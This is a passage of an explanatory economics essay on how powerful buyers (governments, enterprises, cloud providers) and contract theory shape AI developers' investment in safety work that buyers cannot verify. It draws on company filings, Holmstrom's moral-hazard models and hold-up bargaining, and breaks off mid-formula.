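# How powerful buyers affect AI developers' investment in safety that cannot be verified

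## What safety work is hidden from buyers, and who are the powerful buyers?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earn most of their income by selling access to their models, while Google and Meta build theirs within much larger businesses. Some customers pay a monthly subscription, and others, usually organisations, pay by the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and writes.

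Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff time and delay that a developer accepts to make its models less likely to cause harm. Customers can examine some of the results, but much of the work leaves nothing they could inspect or use as evidence in court. A developer in a hurry could cut this work without anyone outside noticing for a long time. Economists have a well-developed theory of sellers whose effort is hidden. Much of it depends on whether the seller faces many small buyers or a few powerful ones, and AI developers have both.

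### What a buyer can check

Before a release, a developer typically tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. A red team tries to make the model misbehave before outsiders do. Security staff guard the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Other staff do alignment research, the study of how to make a model pursue what its developers intend. Sometimes the company holds a model back. Buyers can see only part of each of these measures.

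| Safety work | A buyer can check | A buyer can partly see | A buyer cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Published scores; public tests that the buyer reruns | The developer's summary of its method | How hard staff tried to draw the ability out; tests they ran and left out |
| Red teaming | Whether the model resists known attacks | Outside testers' reports, often shortened | Hours and skill spent; findings that nobody followed up |
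| Security | Certificates and attestations | Summaries of trial break-ins | What staff do between audits |
| Alignment research | Published papers | Rough size of the team | Computing power the team got; whether its results changed the model |
| Holding a model back | Release dates | Announced delays and the reasons given | What the developer did with the time; warnings it overrode |

Certificates are weaker evidence of safety than they sound. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a management system for AI. A buyer learns from these that procedures exist and, if the SOC 2 report is of the more demanding kind, that staff followed them over a period. Neither document measures how safe a model is.

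The work in the right-hand column can look the same from outside whether it is done well or poorly. A red team may report no serious findings because the model is sound, or because the team stopped early. Diligence can even count against a developer, because testers who search harder find more faults, which makes the published report look worse.

Delay is easier to see than most safety work, and it costs the developer money, so it is better evidence than a promise. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that OpenAI recently pulled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model fell short of the company's safety standards. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns. The disclosure came in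 a document for investors, where a false statement carries penalties under securities law. But a customer who reads it learns only that the company waited, not whether its engineers used the time well.

Promises give buyers even less assurance. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Three weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one reader's judgment, and lawyers write prospectuses in standard language. But a customer cannot tell which of the two better describes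 what the company will do, and developers have gone back on safety pledges before.

### The basic terms

Unobservable effort is effort that the buyer cannot see, before or after paying. For example, a developer has logs of the computing power its alignment team received last month, but its customers do not. Customers will not be able to infer the effort later from the results either. Suppose that careful work cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. A year without an accident then has a probability of 99% if the developer did the work and 98% if it did not, so the buyer learns almost nothing from such a year. After ten years without an accident (90% against 82%), the buyer would still have plenty of doubt, and developers replace their models long before that.

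Effort is unverifiable when it cannot be proved to a court or arbitrator, even if the buyer has seen signs of it, so no enforceable contract can depend on it. For example, a ministry might have its own engineers in the developer's office, who see the red team stop early to meet a launch date and correctly conclude that the testing was careless. The contract required "thorough" testing, but in court the developer brings experts who consider two weeks thorough, and the judge has no standard by which to reject their view. What the engineers saw doesn't help the ministry in court, but the ministry can still refuse to buy again, which a customer who saw nothing would have no reason to do.

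Economists call the party that pays for work the principal and the party that does it the agent. Here, the buyer is the principal and the developer is the agent. Moral hazard is the agent's incentive to do less than agreed when the principal cannot observe its effort. Even managers who care a great deal about safety may find, each quarter, that the safety work buyers cannot see is the easiest to postpone.

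Limited liability makes moral hazard worse. Law, contracts or a firm's assets can limit what a developer has to pay after a failure, and a developer that would pay for only part of the damage has less reason to prevent it. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is a large sum for a company whose revenue was $4.6 billion the year before. But *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, notes that the risks Anthropic listed for investors included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No company has enough assets to pay for damage on that scale.

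Buyer power is a buyer's ability to obtain better terms than it would in a market of many small buyers. It depends largely on outside options. A party's outside option is what it would earn from its best alternative if it stopped dealing with the other party. A bank that could move its work to a rival model in a week has a good outside option, but even a very large bank has a poor one if it has spent two years building its software around one model.

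### Three kinds of strong buyer

Governments buy models for office work, software, intelligence and defence, and the Pentagon's contracts are the best known. Unlike a bank, a government can also order a developer to change who may use its models. One summer order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

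Large enterprises buy tokens in bulk for uses such as coding and accounting, and many build the models into their own products. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power regardless of demand. It has been offering discounts to enterprises that sign non-cancellable contracts lasting several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than its sales in the second quarter.

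Cloud providers are the hardest to classify. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The three companies also supply the computing power on which Anthropic trains and runs its models. In its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic called them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Its minimum commitments are $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it expects that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming". The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which is useful in bargaining with it.

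Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, but their shares carry few or no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one, and a single share owned by a company of the founders carries 50.1% of the general voting power. Any influence the cloud providers have comes mostly from distribution and computing power.

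Developers also have more bargaining power than the buyer in many dealings. Roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in 26% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, according to the research firm Sacra, and no single one of them could get a contract clause changed. Larger firms can also become too dependent on a vendor to leave easily. ITPro cites a poll of 500 US executives in which 47% expected their company to stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service tomorrow. The pollster, Zapier, sells automation software and may benefit if people worry about relying on one vendor, so the exact share deserves some caution.

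Even a large cloud provider can depend on its developer. Losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft, which got about 70% of its AI sales, some $24.1 billion, from OpenAI in the 2026 financial year, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*.

### How concentrated the revenue is

Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, has the best public figures on its customers of any AI developer. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In 2025, two customers accounted for 12% each, according to a confidential version of the prospectus that Reuters saw and reported on in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). US accounting rules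 require a company to disclose that a customer exceeds 10% of revenue but not to name it, and Anthropic has named none of the five.

Concentration seems to be falling within 2026 as well. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five brought in 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving 21% for the top five. Given revenue of $16.96 billion in that quarter and $33.24 billion over nine months, the top five must have supplied around 29% in the first half, if they were the same five throughout. On average, each now brings in about a twentieth of sales, so losing one would hurt, but the business would survive. The number of mid-sized customers is also growing, with about 250 customers spending at least $10 million each in the year to September.

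Anthropic's sales channels are far more concentrated than its customer base. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The cloud providers are not strictly buyers in these sales, because Anthropic sets the prices and contracts directly with the people who use Claude. Still, a provider that promoted a rival model, or merely stopped promoting Claude, could do Anthropic more damage than any of the five large customers could.

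The size of the clouds' fee gives some idea of their bargaining strength. Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each marketplace dollar in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, on marketplace sales of about $7.8 billion. If most of that increase went to the three clouds, their share has roughly doubled. However, Hindustan Times describes channel partners as a group that includes the cloud providers and may include others.

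Anthropic's accounting slightly inflates its marketplace share. It counts the full price that a marketplace customer pays as revenue and books the cloud provider's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only what it keeps. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's marketplace share for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 47%.

Much less is known about OpenAI. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has since delayed it and has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have no audited figure for the share of revenue that comes from its largest customers. Even its total revenue is disputed. Press reports in late September put it at about $70 billion a year, which Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected to $50 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, a person familiar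 with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure had counted gross revenue from partnerships. Business Today reports instead that investors had applied a growth rate to the wrong starting figure. Both revenue figures are annualized from a shorter period of sales, and neither is audited.

The closest thing to an audited source is a leaked copy of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, obtained by the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Its article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* says the Financial Times verified the accounts. *OpenAI, adding it up*, a summary of them by capefearadvisors, puts revenue at $13.07 billion, of which 9% came from the Japanese investor SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million). The accounts list these two customers because they own shares, so a larger customer without a stake could be missing. Microsoft was much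 more important as a supplier than as a customer, since OpenAI paid it $17.2 billion that year, which was half of OpenAI's spending and some 57 times what Microsoft paid OpenAI.

Google's and Meta's total sales reveal little about who pays for their models. None of the reports on Anthropic's filing gives a figure for government customers, and the company's five largest customers are unnamed, so it is unknown whether any of them is a government.

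### Two opposed predictions

Economic theory supports two quite different expectations about what such buyers do to hidden safety work.

On the pessimistic view, a strong buyer takes away the developer's return on investment in safety. The developer spends the money first, and the buyer, who can leave or threaten to promote a rival, then bargains the price down until the developer keeps little of the gain. Managers who expect this will spend less, and they will cut the work the buyer cannot see, so published scores could stay excellent.

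On the optimistic view, only a powerful buyer can demand this safety work. A government or a cloud provider can ask for access, employ people who understand the answers, and place a bigger order or none the next year. A person with a $20 subscription cannot send an engineer to sit with the red team, and OpenAI or Anthropic would not notice if that person left in protest. A powerful buyer also has more reason to make these demands, because it has more to lose from a serious accident than any small customer does.

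The two views lead to different predictions that could in principle be tested. If powerful buyers reduce a developer's return on hidden safety work, developers should do less of it as their sales become concentrated among fewer buyers. But if powerful buyers are the ones who can insist on this work, a developer with a single demanding customer should do more of it than one with 40 million undemanding customers.

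## Why can a buyer not simply pay for safety effort it cannot see?

A government or a bank that cannot watch a developer's engineers could still pay for results. It could offer a bonus if the model causes no serious failure during the contract, or demand compensation if it does, and let the developer decide how much safety work to do. Economists have studied such contracts since the 1970s, and under some assumptions they work perfectly. But when failures are rare, the bonus or penalty may have to be many times the value of the contract.

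### The hidden-action model

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave a general analysis of the problem. Applied to a buyer and a developer, events run in this order:

1. The buyer offers a contract that ties payment to a result both sides can observe, and the developer accepts or refuses.
2. The developer chooses its effort, which the buyer cannot see.
3. Effort and luck together produce the result.
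4. The buyer pays what the contract prescribes for that result.

Call the result x, the payment s(x) and the effort a. U measures how much the developer values money, and V(a) is what the effort costs it. E[… | a] is the average over everything luck might bring, given effort a. The buyer looks for the payment rule that leaves it best off, subject to two constraints:

*Participation:* E[U(s(x)) | a] − V(a) ≥ H

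*Incentive:* E[U(s(x)) | a] − V(a) ≥ E[U(s(x)) | a′] − V(a′), for every other effort a′

H is the developer's outside option, and the participation constraint requires that the developer do at least as well by signing as by walking away. The incentive constraint is needed because, after signing, the developer will choose whatever level of effort is most profitable, so a buyer who wants careful work has to make that the most profitable choice. If the buyer could see the effort and prove it, the incentive constraint would be unnecessary, because the contract could penalise any other level of effort.

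### A bonus for avoiding failure

Suppose a package of safety work costs a developer $20 million and lowers the chance of a provable failure during the contract from 2% to 1%. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about how much money they make on average. The buyer offers a bonus, b, on top of the ordinary price if nothing fails.

With a bonus of b, a developer expects 0.99b − $20 million if it does the work and 0.98b if it skips it. The work pays only if 0.01b is at least $20 million, so the bonus must be at least $2 billion.

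With that bonus, the developer expects a profit of 0.99 × $2 billion − $20 million = $1.96 billion. Economists call this a rent, a gain beyond what the developer needed in order to accept. A developer that makes no safety effort expects the same profit, because it still has a 98% chance of collecting the bonus. The buyer cannot reduce the rent by offering a smaller bonus, because the developer would then earn more by skipping the effort.

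A $200 million contract is a tenth the size of this bonus. Even if the buyer made the whole payment depend on a clean record, the safety work would raise the developer's expected income by only $2 million (0.01 × $200 million), so the developer would not spend $20 million on it.

Few buyers would gain from paying the bonus. It costs $1.98 billion on average and lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, so it is worth paying only if a failure would cost the buyer more than $198 billion. A buyer who could see and prove the work would pay $20 million for it, and would gain if a failure would cost more than $2 billion. So a buyer that stands to lose $50 billion would want the work done but be right not to offer the bonus. Several customers could share the cost, since the same work may protect all of them, but their bonuses would have to add up to $2 billion, and each would rather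 the others paid.

The buyer may not know what the work costs, either. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) studies a buyer whose supplier has private information about its production costs and makes an effort that no court can verify, so the best contract has to deal with both problems. In the example, a buyer who suspects that the safety work might cost $30 million would need to offer a $3 billion bonus to be sure the work gets done.

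### The same incentive from a penalty

The developer's incentive to invest in safety comes from the difference between what it receives if the contract ends without a failure and what it receives if a failure occurs. A buyer can create that difference with a penalty instead of a bonus, which in theory solves the problem completely.

*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) uses this idea in a model where the user of an AI system is the principal and the developer chooses between high and low ethical alignment. High alignment costs the developer more and brings the user larger benefits on average. The user sees only the benefits, which also depend on luck. Yoo and Giannetti prove that if the developer is risk-neutral, its choice of alignment and both sides' expected payoffs will be the same as if the user could observe alignment.

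Their proof relies on the contract w = π − α, where w is the developer's reward, π is the benefit from the system and α is a fixed sum they call the "alignment price". The developer receives the entire benefit and pays the user α whatever happens. Since any further gain or loss falls on the developer, it weighs the full value of alignment against the full cost. The user sets α as high as the developer will accept.

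In the safety example, such a contract would make the developer bear the buyer's entire loss from a failure. A smaller penalty would be enough, as long as a failure leaves the developer $2 billion worse off than a clean record. The cheapest such contract for the buyer pays the developer $40 million if nothing fails and charges it $1.96 billion if something does. A developer that does the work then expects 0.99 × $40 million − 0.01 × $1.96 billion = $20 million, which is exactly what the work costs. The developer therefore earns no rent, and the buyer gets hidden work for the same average price as visible work.

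All of this works only if the buyer can collect nearly $2 billion. Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge that their model assumes fully rational developers and ignores pressure from society, but they do not discuss limited liability, which economists have long known to be important. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) call selling the whole project to the agent a "simple but unsatisfying" solution, since a salesperson does not normally buy the company from its owner. They rule it out by allowing payments only from the principal to the agent.

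### Why limited liability and rare disasters defeat the penalty

Suppose the contract caps the developer's liability at the contract price, $200 million. The buyer can then collect $200 million after a failure, but the developer's payoffs with and without a failure must still differ by $2 billion, so the buyer must offer a bonus of $1.8 billion. The developer's rent falls only from $1.96 billion to $1.76 billion. Each dollar the buyer can collect reduces the rent by one dollar, so the rent disappears only once the developer can lose the full $1.96 billion.

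The largest developers could pay the penalty. Anthropic has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, which is many times the amount. But Anthropic would have to agree to risk almost ten times the value of the contract, and a developer with other customers can refuse. Smaller developers would go bankrupt with most of the penalty unpaid.

The difficulty grows as failures become rarer, because the gap equals the cost of the work divided by the reduction in the chance of failure. If the same $20 million lowered the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, the gap would have to be $200 billion, which is more than Anthropic's cash. A buyer would therefore be least likely to collect after the disasters that worry people most.

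Similar problems arise outside AI. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) gives the examples of a firm guarding against industrial hazards, a hospital preventing medical errors and a bank checking its loans. None of them can be made to bear the full cost of a large accident. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best contract for a continuing relationship. The principal suspends the agent's pay as soon as a loss occurs, and the agent's business expands only after a long enough period without one. The agent therefore risks losing future income, which can be worth more than its current assets. This works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

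A developer also has plenty to lose outside the contract. Investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion when it listed, so a fall of just 0.1% would cost its shareholders $2 billion. If a failure would become public and customers would blame the company, its managers may already have reason enough to spend the $20 million. This incentive seems sufficient for cheap precautions against visible failures, but it is much less likely to be enough when nobody would trace the harm to the developer or when precautions are expensive. If holding a model back cost $1 billion and also lowered the chance of failure from 2% to 1%, the developer would need to stand to lose $100 billion from a failure for the delay to be worthwhile.

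Risk-averse companies are even harder to motivate. Holmstrom assumed a risk-averse agent because moral hazard is avoidable with a risk-neutral one. A risk-averse developer facing a 1% chance of losing $1.96 billion, even after doing everything right, would ask for more than $20 million to accept the contract. The buyer would have to pay that on top of the cost of the work.

### What the buyer should tie payment to

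A clean record is almost no evidence of effort, so the buyer has to learn from failures, which are also weak evidence. In the example, skipping the work doubles the chance of a failure, but if careful and careless developers were equally common, one failure in three would still happen to a careful one. The buyer could judge effort better with other evidence.

Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what the result already carries. Even a very noisy signal of this kind has some value if it is free, because the contract can give it a small weight in setting the payment.

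The principle also implies that a buyer should ignore details of an outcome that reveal nothing more about effort. Holmstrom's example is accident insurance. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, a risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible for small and large accidents, because the size of the damage gives no further evidence of how carefully the person drove. Likewise, if a developer's safety work changes only how likely a failure is, a penalty that rises with the damage exposes a risk-averse developer to more risk without giving the buyer better evidence of effort.

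In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds that the performance of other agents can help separate effort from luck. If a government bought from several developers and all of them suffered break-ins in the same month, that would suggest a new method of attack. If only one did, neglect would be a more likely explanation.

Better signals could greatly lower the price. Suppose the buyer can also observe near misses, such as an intruder who gets into the developer's network but is caught before reaching the weights, and that the safety work lowers the chance of at least one near miss from 60% to 30%. A bonus for having none would need to be only $20 million / 0.3, or about $67 million, which a $200 million contract could cover, and it would leave the developer a rent of about $27 million.

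Developers usually discover their own near misses, so a bonus for having none would reward a developer for not looking or for not reporting what it found. A useful signal must be hard for the developer to control, which is the main attraction of outside audits.

Both sides must also be able to observe the signal, and a court must accept it, so a contract cannot base payment on the impressions of engineers whom the buyer places in the developer's office. Holmstrom notes that employers do use such information informally, and that concern for their reputation keeps them from abusing it. Such arrangements depend on repeated dealing.

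### Rewards for what the buyer can measure

So far we have assumed that the developer works only on safety. In practice, it also works on capability, speed and how rarely the model refuses a request, all of which buyers can measure well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding these qualities and hoping that safety will follow can be worse than offering no reward at all.

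One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher has limited time, and an hour spent on test preparation is an hour not spent encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. Under the proposal, a teacher who spends the hour on anything else gives up pay. An employer can therefore encourage a task either by rewarding it directly or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. When nobody can measure the task, only the second method will help.

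Suppose a buyer offers a bonus for benchmark scores. For every two engineers the developer adds to capability work, it hires one and moves the other from hidden safety work. Each engineer on capability is worth $3 million to the buyer. The best bonus depends on what a safety engineer is worth:

| Value of one safety engineer | Gain from two more on capability | Loss from one fewer on safety | Best bonus per capability engineer |
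|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $6 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| $4 million | $6 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| $8 million | $6 million | $8 million | None |

These figures follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for two tasks of which only one is measurable. If the measurement is exact, the best reward is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more hidden work, and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much hidden work each unit of measured work displaces (half a unit in the table). If the measurement is noisy and the developer is risk-averse, the best positive reward is even smaller.

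In the last row, the formula gives −$1 million, which would mean fining the developer for capability. The developer could escape the fine by making the model do worse on the test, so the buyer's best choice is to offer no bonus, even though the benchmark in the example measures capability perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's building example is an extreme case of this. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor attends to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and time spent on one takes time directly from the other, the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. This is a problem for the contract in Yoo and Giannetti's proof, whatever the developer can afford to pay. Their contract gives the developer all the benefits the parties can observe. If those benefits leave out unmeasured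 harms, the developer has the strongest possible incentive to neglect those harms.

A developer can also improve some measures in ways that are useless to the buyer, or harmful. For example, it can lower a model's refusal rate by teaching the model to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, which takes a lot of work, or by making it more willing to answer everything. The buyer's count of refusals would improve either way. Holmström describes something similar at the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. By the estimate he cites, the accounts brought the bank $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

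He also discusses BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, which he thinks was probably one of many causes. Exploration produced results that managers could count, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system seemed to carry little risk, so the company neglected safety under pressure. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. An AI developer that neglected red-teaming before a launch would be acting in much the same way.

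### When weak incentives are better

Weak incentives for measured work make sense when the hidden work is valuable and competes with it for the same people and computing power. They also depend on the developer doing some safety work without being paid specifically for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point, so they still make some effort on a fixed wage. This is probably true of many safety researchers. But if a developer's managers would do no hidden safety work under any contract, a flat fee would give the buyer less capability and no more safety.

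Strong incentives do less damage when the two kinds of work support each other. Research that helps a model follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a bonus for usefulness would then encourage some safety work too. C₁₂ in the formula is negative in this case, and the best reward is larger than the value of the measured work alone would justify, at least when the measurement is exact.

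Giving the tasks to different people also helps. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. An AI developer could pay its product staff by results while keeping its safety team's pay and computing budget independent of sales and launch dates. A buyer could ask for this in a contract and check that the team exists, but would find it much harder to check whether the developer diverted the team's computing power to a product launch as a deadline approached.

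## When does a powerful buyer reduce safety investment?

The buyer in the previous section set its terms before the developer did any work, but developers often have to pay for safety work before they negotiate the price. A developer in that position will spend less on safety if it expects the buyer to bargain away part of the return. Economists call this problem hold-up, and it is the basis for the pessimistic view of powerful buyers.

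### How hold-up works

Suppose a developer spends s million dollars on safety, which makes its model worth 20√s million dollars more to one large buyer. Each extra dollar spent adds less value than the one before. Because the spending is unverifiable, the two cannot agree a price for it in advance, so they bargain over the extra value after the buyer sees how safe the model is. The developer keeps a fraction f of that value, its bargaining share.

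If the buyer and the developer were one company, they would choose s to make 20√s − s as large as possible. An extra dollar of spending adds 10/√s dollars of value, so they would stop at s = 100, where it adds exactly one dollar. A separate developer pays the whole cost but receives only 20f√s. It stops where 10f/√s = 1, which gives

s = 100f²

| Developer's share, f | Safety spending | Value to the buyer before paying | Developer's gain | Buyer's gain |
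|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 160 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 32 |

When the developer's share falls from a half to a fifth, its safety spending falls from $25 million to $4 million. The buyer's gain also falls, from $50 million (half of $100 million) to $32 million (four-fifths of $40 million). A buyer this strong would therefore like to promise the developer half. But once the developer has spent the money, the buyer does better by demanding four-fifths, so in a single sale the developer has no reason to believe the promise.

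A buyer can also be strong because it has a good alternative, and this need not reduce safety spending. Suppose a rival's model would give the buyer a gain of $10 million. The two sides then bargain only over the gain beyond that, 20√s − 10. With f = 0.5, the developer receives $45 million instead of $50 million, but an extra dollar of safety raises the price by as much as before, so it still spends $25 million. Spending collapses only if the rival's offer is worth more than $50 million to the buyer, because the developer could no longer recover its costs.

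Having other potential customers can increase a developer's safety investment, provided they value the same safety work. If a second buyer would pay 10√s for it, a developer with a share of 0.2 is sure of 10√s and gets a fifth of the remaining 10√s. Its total is 12√s, so it spends $36 million instead of $4 million. Hold-up should therefore be worst for work that only one customer wants, such as safeguards built for a single ministry's classified network.

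### What the buyer has to see

All of this assumes that the buyer sees the safety work before it bargains. If it cannot, the price depends on what the buyer believes, and doing more work does not raise the price. If the developer keeps the whole gain (f = 1) and the buyer believes s is 100, the buyer pays $200 million extra whether or not the developer does the work, so the developer is $100 million better off skipping it. A buyer who understands this will pay nothing extra. So in a single sale, a developer has no incentive to do unobservable work, whatever its bargaining share.

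Hold-up therefore applies to effort that is unverifiable but at least partly visible to the buyer, such as red teaming that outside testers have reported on. It explains little about effort the buyer cannot see, such as how much computing power an alignment team received last month. A strong buyer might still reduce that effort by leaving the developer with less money for work its managers fund because they believe in it, but that is a different and looser argument.

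### Where buyer power comes from

The example took the bargaining share as given. Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo (2007), in *Buyer Power and Quality Improvements*, work out what determines it in a model with one producer and two retailers. The producer first chooses the quality of its product, at a cost it cannot recover, and no contract can specify that quality. Each retailer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the producer accepts both, one or neither.

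Since the retailers make the offers, one might expect them to take everything. In fact each gets only its marginal contribution, meaning the total profit with both retailers minus the total profit with the other one alone. If both together bring in 100 and either alone would bring in 80, each retailer gets 20 and the producer keeps 60. A retailer that asked for more would lose the business, because the producer and the other retailer could do better without it. (Other outcomes are possible in which the producer gets up to 80. Battigalli and colleagues select the one that the retailers prefer.)

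A buyer is powerful, on this account, when the seller cannot easily replace it. That depends partly on how similar the buyers are. If consumers regard the two shops as interchangeable, the producer can sell just as much through one of them, and neither shop has any power. It also depends on the producer's costs. When each further unit costs more to make than the last, the retailers compete for limited capacity, and goods that one of them turns down are useful for supplying the other. In their worked version the producer's share of total profit is

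(1 + σ + 2kσ) / (1 + σ + 2kσ + 4k)

where σ measures how interchangeable the retailers are and k is larger when the cost of an extra unit rises more slowly.

| How interchangeable the retailers are | Producer's share, steeply rising costs (k = 1) | Producer's share, nearly flat costs (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 20% | 2% |
| Somewhat (σ = 1) | 50% | 35% |
| Very (σ = 4) | 76% | 68% |

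For an AI developer, this suggests that a buyer's size alone is a poor guide to its power. Two cloud marketplaces that sell the same model to the same companies are close substitutes, so a developer that lost one would keep many of the customers through the other. A defence ministry and a hospital chain serve different users, so a developer that lost either would lose all of that buyer's business. The cost of an extra unit depends on how much spare computing power the developer has. A developer that is short of chips can give a departing buyer's capacity to someone else. One that has committed to pay for more computing power than it needs can serve another buyer at almost no extra cost, which puts it in the weak position shown in the right-hand column.

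Because the producer's share is below 100%, it chooses a lower quality than would maximise total profit, and quality falls further as the retailers become harder to replace. Consumers are worse off even though prices do not rise for any given quality. The retailers may lose too. When costs are nearly flat and the retailers serve almost separate markets, the producer gets so little that it barely invests, and both retailers would earn more if they were somewhat easier to replace. This is the same effect as the fall from $50 million to $32 million in the example above, but this model does not assume the bargaining shares.

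Battigalli and colleagues add two extensions that matter for AI. If the producer can also choose how steeply its costs rise, it keeps them steeper than is efficient, because scarcity improves its bargaining position. And if the same firms deal with each other indefinitely and value next period's profit at more than half of this period's, they can sustain an understanding in which good quality earns the producer a larger share later. This makes the efficient quality possible, but the firms may not settle on that understanding.

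The result also depends on the kind of investment the seller makes. Battigalli and colleagues cite other models in which large buyers give a seller more incentive to cut its production costs.

### A model of the AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies the same logic to a developer that supplies several competing firms. One of his examples is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation would suffer. Events run in this order:

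1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add itself.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Safety investment here means collecting data and training on it. If the developer uses n units and a firm adds k units of its own, the safety of that firm's product is k + n^ρ. A model with no added safety work has n = 1. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, is the transferability of the developer's work. At ρ = 0.5, 100 units from the developer add as much safety to a travel agency's product as 10 units of the agency's own data, because the agency's data suit its business better. But the developer's work makes every firm's product safer.

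Tsoy uses Nash-in-Nash bargaining to set the fees. Each firm and the developer divide the gain from their own deal, taking all the other deals as settled. The developer's bargaining power in each negotiation is φ, so a low φ means that buyers are powerful.

Firms keep adding safety work until another unit would cost more than it saves them in accidents. They therefore bring their product up to a level k_m and add nothing if the developer has already reached it:

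k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the extra cost of accidents in a model with no added safety work, β is how fast that cost falls with more data, λ is the price of a unit of data to the firm, and A is how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise. The developer's choice, in Tsoy's Theorem 5.2, depends on two quantities:

n_s = (m × (φMq\*/B) × (ρλ/λ_p))^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (m × (φMq\*/B) × (ρβbA/λ_p))^(1/(1+ρβ))

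The developer invests the smaller of the two, or nothing (n = 1) if the smaller is below 1. Here m is the number of firms and λ_p is the developer's cost per unit of data. The ratio Mq\*/B equals 1 if the firms pay by subscription and is lower if they pay per token.

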